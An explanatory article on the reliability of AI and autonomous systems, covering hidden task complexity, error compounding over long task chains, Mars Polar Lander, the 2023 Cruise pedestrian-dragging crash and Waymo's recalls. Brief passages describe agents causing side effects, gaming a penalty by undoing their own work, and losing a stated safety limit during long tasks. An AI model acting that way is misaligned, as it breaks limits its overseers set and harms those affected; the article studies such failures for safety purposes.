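# Reliability of AI systems in real-world deployment: how tasks with hidden complexity produce harmful failures

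## What reliability means and why real tasks are harder than they look

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how dependably it does its task under the conditions in which people use it. Developers more often publish average test scores, such as the share of exam questions a medical model answers correctly or programming problems a coding model solves. A high score doesn't establish that a system is reliable, because a typical test supplies the relevant facts and ends once the system answers. Real tasks also involve conditions, limits, interactions and people that their descriptions leave out. This omitted part is a task's hidden complexity. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or changing files, as well as producing text.

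Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Besides injury, NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) counts destroyed property, environmental damage and the loss of a mission as harm. A specification is any statement of what a system should do, such as a list of requirements, a typed instruction or the objective that a developer trains a model to pursue. A specification gap is a difference between the specification and what the people affected needed.

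A self-driving campus shuttle illustrates the other basic terms. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, perhaps campus roads in clear weather at under 25 kilometres an hour. Its fallback is what it does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping and calling a person. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under certain conditions around it. A shuttle stopped on a railway crossing is a hazard because people could be hurt if a train comes. If fog rolls in as the shuttle reaches the rails and it stops as designed, the fallback creates this hazard.

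Engineers often define reliability more narrowly, as meeting a specification. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines it as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. By that definition, a perfectly reliable part can still contribute to a disaster if its requirements were wrong. An operator who breaks a procedure because following it would cause an accident is, in the paper's terms, unreliable but safe.

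### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, entered the atmosphere and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traced the probable cause to the software that switched off the descent engines.

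The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, and the first leg to signal contact would trigger the shutdown. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a landing.

The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while it still hung from its parachute. The jolt could produce a brief false signal in the sensors. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always filled two consecutive readings, so the software stored "touchdown" for that leg and kept the value after the signal ended. At 40 metres the radar enabled the shutdown logic, which first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that indicated contact in mid-air. By then none did, so all three passed. With a working sensor and a stored touchdown for the same leg, the software cut the engines.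 The lander was falling at 13 metres a second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

Nobody can confirm this sequence, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board rated six other failures as plausible but had little doubt about the cause. Engineers had twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

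The history of the requirements explains why this error was missed. A system-level rule forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. JPL found that when engineers wrote the software specification, they carried over the neighbouring rules but left that one out. The programmers therefore had no written reason to clear the stored value, and the testers had none to check it. Even the original rule did not mention the false signals it was meant to guard against. Another rule required the software to start reading the sensors early, a sensible precaution against the sudden jumps in processor load that had affected previous missions.

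Engineers had several chances to catch the error. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signal two weeks before the code review, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend that review. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running but missed the error, because a faulty drawing had led to miswired sensors. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not repeat the unfolding test. Just before the landing, a group of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. The error was discovered when a test engineer working on the sister craft pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out anyway. Adding one line of code to reset the stored value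 fixed the error.

Dulac and colleagues hold that the legs and the software both performed correctly. The software was correct only by its own specification. It violated the system-level rule, and the JPL reviewers describe a logic error. On either reading, better-made parts would not have saved the mission. A hundred identical landers with the same jolt in their legs would all have crashed in the same way.

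### Five sources of hidden complexity

The lander's designers knew their task unusually well and had years to write it down. Most people who give a task to an AI system write a few sentences. What they leave out tends to come from five places:

- Limits that nobody states. A guest who offers to clear out the fridge knows, without a word from anyone, to leave the insulin.
- Rare conditions. A commuter's route works every day until a marathon closes the bridge.
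- Interactions with other systems and people. Two flatmates each notice that the milk has run out, and both buy some.
- Long chains of steps. A cake with thirty correct steps and one mix-up between salt and sugar goes in the bin.
- Stand-in measures of success. A call centre that pays staff for short calls gets short calls, and customers who ring back.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the problem of unstated limits in general terms and calls it "negative side effects". An objective that covers one aspect of an environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else in it. An agent that pursues the objective hard enough may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective only covers dirt.

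A designer could penalise an agent for breaking vases, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a complex environment holds too many kinds of "vases" to list. Researchers therefore looked for a general rule against side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for side effects in a small simulated world where the reward covers only reaching a goal, and a careless route changes the surroundings in a way the agent cannot reverse. One natural rule is to penalise any departure from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but an agent could then lower its penalty by undoing its own work, like a waiter who brings the soup and then carries it back to the kitchen.

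### The arithmetic of long chains

Long chains of steps are the only source on the list whose effect is easy to calculate. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

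A system that gets 99% of steps right looks nearly finished on a test of single steps but fails most tasks that take 100 steps. The same formula gives the longest task a system can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. At a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps for 99% accuracy and about 6,900 for 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) concluded optimistically in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that improvements too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

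They state that their formula assumes that the success rate per step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the system never recovers from an error. Both assumptions can be wrong, which can skew the formula's estimates in different directions.

Errors can lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots and most current agents) a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models that reasoned in writing before answering were largely unaffected by the planted mistakes.

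In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small reasoning model chains of 24 and 48 sums, with the first 24 sums identical in both. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one. Based on a follow-up experiment, Zhao attributed most of the loss to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model showed the same pattern. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to estimate reliability on long tasks by multiplying success rates from short ones.

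During a long task, an agent can also lose track of a limit that somebody did state. An agent that works for hours has to condense its record of the work so far. The usual methods keep whatever seems relevant to the task, so they can drop a safety limit that was given at the start and may not come up again until the agent breaks it. *Governance Decay*, a study that *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites in its survey of long-running agents, documents this loss.

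The share of tasks that succeed depends on how risk is spread across them, as well as on the average success rate per step. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half fail at 2% of their steps. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed (all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones), compared with 37% if every task had the same 1% risk per step. As hard tasks fail, easy ones make up more of those that remain, so the average risk appears to fall as the work goes on, although no single task has become safer.

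That effect lies behind a recent dispute. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, had found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls during a task. ("Hazard rate" is the statistical term for the risk of failure at each moment.) Zhao has since proved that the data behind Hamilton's analysis cannot establish that the risk falls, because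 a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task and further assumptions.

More troubling for anyone who needs high reliability, Ord points out that two formulas fit the measurements about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

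Error correction pulls the other way. If a check catches nine errors in ten and a second attempt repairs them, 99% per step becomes 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Voting can do better still. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into single steps and asked a language model for each step again and again, until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single rival, it wins with probability

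pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

When p is 99%, requiring a lead of two votes raises success per step to about 99.99%. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of making no errors from 37% to 99%. A lead of four would give about the same 99% chance over a million steps. The researchers tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Their system completed a 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

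The puzzle suits voting because its rules are complete, the researchers divided it into steps in advance, and a wrong vote does no harm until the system acts on it. Voting needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, requiring a two-vote lead lowers the chance of success to 31%. Voting also doesn't help when the voters share a mistake, so Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted answers, which they think signal confused reasoning. If the instructions omit a limit, voting among copies of a model can't supply it, because every copy received the same instructions.

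### Whether complex systems must have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a much gloomier view of such safeguards after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His argument, as Dulac and colleagues describe it, depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling when a change in one part rapidly alters the others. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in an unforeseen way, and the effects will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices add parts, which create more interactions. Perrow concluded that accidents in these systems are "normal" and that nobody should build one whose accidents would be catastrophic.

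The history of engineering offers some support for this. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Mars Polar Lander had three sensors, any of which could stop the engines. This protected the craft if one sensor missed the ground, but it also meant that a false signal from any of the three could end the mission.

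Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They observed two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and credited four practices: leaders give safety the same priority as performance, frontline staff have authority to act within a clear chain of command, everyone learns constantly from near misses and simulations, and there is ample backup equipment and staff. On this view, good organisation can keep even a complex and tightly coupled system safe.

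Dulac and colleagues reject both positions, though they have a stake in the matter because they advocate a rival approach that analyses the technology and the organisation as one system. They object that the high-reliability researchers picked systems that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that their organisations had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their work. Even the celebrated authority of the most junior sailor on a carrier only allows that sailor to call off a landing. Dulac and colleagues also argue, against Perrow, that backup equipment is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a dangerous material,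 simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, don't require engineers to foresee every possible cause of an accident.

The objection to the high-reliability school seems the stronger of the two, and it applies fairly strongly to AI. No developer has nearly complete knowledge of how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar instruction, so the good record of aircraft carriers is weak evidence that careful organisation will be enough. Perrow's forecast is harder to assess, because a system with a safe record could still have an accident later. But coupling is partly a choice. A company can loosen the coupling between an agent and its bank account by holding the agent's payments overnight for a clerk to check, instead of letting the agent send them directly.

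## A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it: Cruise, 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in September 2021. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then began a fallback manoeuvre to pull over out of traffic, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

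Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise. The company hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on Cruise for its data, but its timings and speeds come from the car's recordings, and several of its findings are unflattering to Cruise.

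### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light with a Nissan on its left. When the light changed, both set off towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian (10 mph is about 16 km/h).

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
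| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she pauses | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
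| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The robotaxi's sensors had detected her 38 seconds before the impact, and the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that she would be clear of its lane in time, so the car sped up for 2.6 seconds while she was still crossing in front of it. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car's speed more than doubled in that time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to slow down or otherwise act to protect the pedestrian.

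About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's route but did not account for a collision between the two. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, and the robotaxi braked for an unidentified object in the road.

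### Why the software chose to pull over

The software's collision detection subsystem registered impacts and chose what the car would do next. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others. The choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

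The subsystem registered this collision and did not need to recognise a pedestrian to treat it as serious, because Cruise had designed it to handle anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle. But it got the location of the impact wrong. The software determined which side of the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close to the bumper that the car's lidars, which measure distances with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

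A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software used a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb and parks. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled in the software's map, so the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop. The car pulled away a twentieth of a second after it halted.

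A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. A check designed to catch mechanical trouble ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software registered a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

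Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps." The car was already pulling over when they connected, and it was not designed to wait for them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman calls this kind of problem "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system works as built but its design cannot handle the situation. As with Mars Polar Lander, more reliable parts would not have helped.

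### The missing condition

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane raises the risk of another crash and may block an ambulance. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman warns that this name is too strong, because it refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest risk available.

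Cruise also had reasons to keep the road clear. Its stranded cars had blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged a design that moved quickly. Regulators still count stopped cars as a problem: CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* covers stoppages as well as collisions. (The CPUC is the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides.)

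The specification gap lay in what the software had to establish before it moved the car. It needed to know whether anyone was underneath. Instead it estimated which side had taken the impact, and a side impact counted as permission to drive. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under it. Combined with his advice to wait briefly for remote help, this gives a rule:

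*After contact with anything that may be a person, the car stays still until its software has located everyone who was close to it, including anyone underneath, or until a human with a view of the scene allows it to move.*

The rule would have kept the robotaxi in place using information it already had. The software had registered a collision with a possible person and had no reliable position for them. Neither a mistake about the side of the impact nor the error in the map would have changed the result.

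The rule would also cause new problems. A car that followed it on a railway crossing, or while on fire, could turn one injury into several deaths. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and the software must be able to recognise when they apply. A car that hit a cardboard box would stay in the road until somebody had looked at the video. If many cars asked for help at once, the staff could fall behind.

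The staff can also be wrong. Cruise's remote team reported this crash as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and nothing in the records shows that anyone working for Cruise did. Waiting for a human check is worthwhile only if the person doing it can see beneath and around the car and has been trained to assume the worst.

The rule also needs a defined trigger. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it, and the vehicle began to move, then stopped again without touching the rider (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare fault in which a vehicle could set off from a standstill after losing track of someone lying right next to it. That person might never have touched the vehicle, so a rule that applies only after a collision would not always protect them. Applying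 the rule whenever the software loses track of anyone would be unworkable, because pedestrians constantly disappear behind parked vans. A reasonable compromise is to apply it after a collision and also when the software loses track of someone last detected within a metre or two of the stationary car.

Even with these complications, the rule seems better than the fallback Cruise used, because waiting unnecessarily usually delays other drivers by only a few minutes, while moving the car unnecessarily can maim someone.

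### The human driver and the rarity of the crash

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without the Nissan's hit-and-run driver. The police also judged that driver "most at fault", though they cited the pedestrian as well. Cruise's staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". This defence works better for some of the pedestrian's injuries than for others.

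Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the robotaxi's first impact with the pedestrian. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. But the margin was narrow. On those figures, a driver who started braking 2 seconds after the Nissan hit her would have stopped about 3 metres short. One who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at less than half the robotaxi's speed, and one who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking at all.

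A computer should be able to react in less than 2 seconds. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented the collision. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds before that. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the software was confident she would be gone, then excuses the late braking because a human could not have done better.

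The defence fails for the dragging, because the Nissan driver's actions explain how the pedestrian came to be under the robotaxi but not why the robotaxi then moved. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, too few to give a precise rate. The risk for any one car was low, but a fleet of 950 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would reach 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

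Rarity is also a weak excuse when a fallback fails. A fallback runs only when something has already gone wrong, so it usually operates in unusual situations, and millions of miles of ordinary driving hardly test it. A fleet with this defect might still injure fewer people than human drivers do, which would be an argument for keeping robotaxis. The defect would still need fixing, and Cruise had a software update to fix it within a month.

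### The recall, the missing disclosure and the end of the service

Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless software in November 2023. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise did not explain how in the filing. An update that only improved the estimate of where an impact occurred would have kept the car still in this case, but the car could still move whenever that estimate was wrong in some other way.

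By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise kept its cars on the road, and Koopman reports that its chief executive justified this by calling the event an extremely rare "edge case". So the cars kept using the same fallback for three more weeks. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended the company's driverless permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

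Regulators might have acted sooner if Cruise had told them plainly what had happened. At its meetings with officials on 3 October, staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of those meetings, and that Cruise's staff did not compensate by describing the dragging. By their own account, staff discussed the dragging fully that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies, which saw the whole video. According to the DMV's suspension order, which CPUC (2023) reproduced that December, the department learned of the car's second movement from another agency. NHTSA received a copy of the video on 3 October, but its *Consent Order* records that Cruise's written reports left out the dragging until 3 November.

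Three sets of penalties followed:

- The CPUC imposed $112,500, its maximum. Claims Journal (2024) gives the calculation as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked it to explain why it should not pay more.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in September 2024, along with at least two years of regular reports on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations.
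- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 under a three-year agreement that suspends prosecution if Cruise complies.

Cruise also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

The criminal case casts doubt on part of the company's own inquiry. In that inquiry, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

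The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. GM (2024) announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It did not mention the crash, so how much the crash contributed is a matter of judgement. By the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, none of Cruise's software was driving on public roads. Investigators had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

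## Rare road conditions and overloaded human helpers: Waymo, 2025–2026

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept expanding after Cruise closed. By November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed five safety recalls with NHTSA, each for a situation that drivers meet only occasionally.

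Waymo owns all its cars, so it can carry out this kind of recall without taking them to a garage. It sends them new software or keeps them off certain roads, sometimes within hours. The company writes the filings itself, and they are only a few pages long, but they must describe the defect, and the descriptions are fairly candid.

Software can mishandle a rare situation by failing to detect it, or by detecting it and responding badly. Better sensors fix only the first problem, and in at least three of the five recalls the software had detected what mattered.

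| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Did the software detect it? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then drove on |
| May 2026 | Flooded fast road | 3,791 | Yes | Slowed but did not stop |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | Not always | Drove in at speed |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | Unclear | Entered and kept going |
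| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Yes, at first | Stopped, then moved off |

### School buses and the rule about keeping out of the way

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) is out, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's software followed this rule. It also had features to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses.

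NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two rules conflicted. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, but the software would then calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would drive on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

The priority rule existed before the fault appeared. Cars began to pass buses in this way only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified its own car as an obstacle to a stopped bus. An engineer who reviewed only the rule about stop arms might have found nothing new in it.

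Each rule was sensible by itself, but their ranking left a specification gap. The software did not reliably prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. For a similar reason, the Cruise robotaxi had moved off while a person was underneath it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Georgia. It asked Waymo about every phase of a bus stop, including when the stop arm has only begun to extend and when the last children are getting on or off. Waymo decided on an urgent software change on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for passing stopped school buses, and none had hit anyone. The company's safety board voted for a recall on 2 December,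 after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

### Water that called for a stop

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove in at reduced speed. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists the danger as loss of control.

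The software had the right information but chose to slow down, which is the right response to a puddle but does little good in water deep enough to lift a car. The defect affected only faster roads. Waymo left the form's box for the cause blank, but the software may have avoided stopping on those roads because a stopped car can be hit from behind. If so, it was weighing the familiar danger of a rear-end collision against the unfamiliar danger of deep water.

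The recall covers driverless software going back to March 2022, so this fault may have been in the fleet for four years before a vehicle met enough water on a fast enough road to expose it. The school-bus fault, by contrast, was removed 11 weeks after the release that introduced it.

### Between the cones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways without public passengers (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but at roadworks, people on foot stand close to fast traffic.

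On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that the road authority had scheduled. The software did not recognise the signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures.

Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributes this to another failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

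Driving software of this kind has to compare the risks of its options. A car that faces a hazard in its lane can brake, stay behind it or steer around it. If a gap between two cones looks less risky than the hazard, the car takes the gap. This account is partly guesswork, because Waymo does not name the hazards its cars were avoiding, but the fault resembles the one with the buses in that the software put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one.

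Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. It filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June and amended it on 2 July, once every car had the new software. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had strayed into a construction zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. At the end of July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

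### California's freeway ban

The repair either failed or was too limited. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers present, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. Three cars had just driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame; Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to 5 November.

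The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to get past a police "traffic break". During a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo car went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

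In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first encountering a traffic break after moving to California. It was confusing, but the police officer swerving across the road with lights on clearly didn't want drivers to race past, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind. The example makes it harder to separate detecting from choosing, because software can track every vehicle correctly and still not represent the weaving as an order to stay back.

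Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in every market, although the order covered only California. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each for 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that the recall for closed lanes lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo attributes the events to unusual circumstances. That explanation doesn't make clear whether the software missed the closures or detected them and drove in anyway.

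At the end of November, the ban was still in force and Waymo was working on a remedy. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Paoletto, that means proving that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Paoletto adds that Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

The other November recall followed a collision and concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Because of the defect, a car that had stopped for a hand signal might not stay stopped. The robotaxi seems to have dropped an instruction that still applied because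 the officer was out of sight. This is roughly the reverse of the fault in Mars Polar Lander, whose software kept a signal after it had stopped being true. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Why restrictions came before repairs

For both floods and freeways, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive, before it changed their software. On the same day as the San Antonio flood, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The new software for construction zones took four weeks to start reaching the cars.

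Engineers can impose a restriction quickly because they need to know only where the danger is, not why the software fails there. They also avoid the risk of hurriedly changing how the software ranks hazards, which could disrupt other driving behaviour, as the August release did around buses.

However, a restriction works only as well as someone can predict the danger. The flood restriction relies on forecasting deep water instead of responding to it, and a forecast would miss a burst water main on a dry afternoon. Restrictions also reduce the number of rides the company can offer, which gives it a reason to lift them early.

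School buses are among the most predictable road hazards because they run on school days, in the morning and the afternoon. The Austin Independent School District asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at those times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It said it believed its November update was sufficient and that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported.

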